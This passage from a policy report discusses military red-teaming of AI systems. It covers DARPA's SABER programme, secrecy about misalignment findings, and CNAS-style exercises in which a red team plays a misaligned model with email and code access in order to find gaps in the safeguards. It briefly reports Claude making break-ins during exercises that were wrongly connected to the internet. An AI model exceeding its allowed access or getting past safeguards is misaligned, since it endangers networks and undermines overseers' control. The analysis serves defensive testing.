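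Limits on publication apply at the end of the process, but they affect other teams' tests. DARPA must review and approve anything that SABER's participants, including university researchers, want to publish. If a finding is withheld, a commercial developer or another programme with the same fault may not learn of it, and a mistake in the team's method that an outsider would have caught may go unnoticed. SABER's government team will compile its lessons for others to use, which helps share knowledge of faults within the Department.

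Secrecy is easy to defend for a working method of attack, and it can also be justified for misalignment, because an enemy could exploit a wrong objective. An enemy who learned that the recogniser relied on gravel would know where to park its tanks to avoid detection. The Department could repair the recogniser and then publish the general lesson that testers should vary the ground. METR and Anthropic have a similar argument over redactions, but theirs concerns trade secrets.

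### What only armed forces can stage

The military can also run tests that commercial testers cannot. American law forbids private companies to jam radio or satellite navigation signals, and hacking someone else's equipment is a crime. SABER's teams can do both to real vehicles on a government range, with the owners' consent. They can also see how a fault in one part affects the rest of the vehicle, such as whether false camera input makes it stop or drive into a ditch.

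Armed forces such as the US Army also keep units whose regular job is to play the enemy in exercises. Such a unit watches what works and changes its tactics, so it might accidentally find the gravel recogniser's weakness within days by hiding its tanks in a field. A commercial tester with a fixed set of images would have to think of that case in advance.

Ordinary troops can also find faults. An announcement carried by the 315th Airlift Wing describes plans for isolated test areas on government networks, and for experiments in which troops try frontier models and report to the developers in real time. This would give the companies evidence from realistic work that they could not easily collect themselves. The test areas must actually be isolated, because Claude's break-ins began in exercises that were mistakenly connected to the internet, and a similar mistake on a military network could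 do far more harm.

These strengths would be most useful against misalignment in the kind of exercise CNAS recommends, in which the red team plays the model. The team gets whatever access the model would have, such as email accounts and code repositories, and looks for ways to cause harm that the safeguards would not catch. Running the exercise on a copy of a headquarters network, with real duty officers, would test the people as well as the software. It would show how much damage a model with a wrong objective could do, but not whether the model has such an objective.

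If a human red team gets past the safeguards, officials know what to repair. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop a model, which may work faster than any human team and know the software better. Another model could play the attacker instead, but CNAS cautions that this works only if the second model is about as capable as the first and independent of it. The need for independence is a good reason to choose a model from a different developer.
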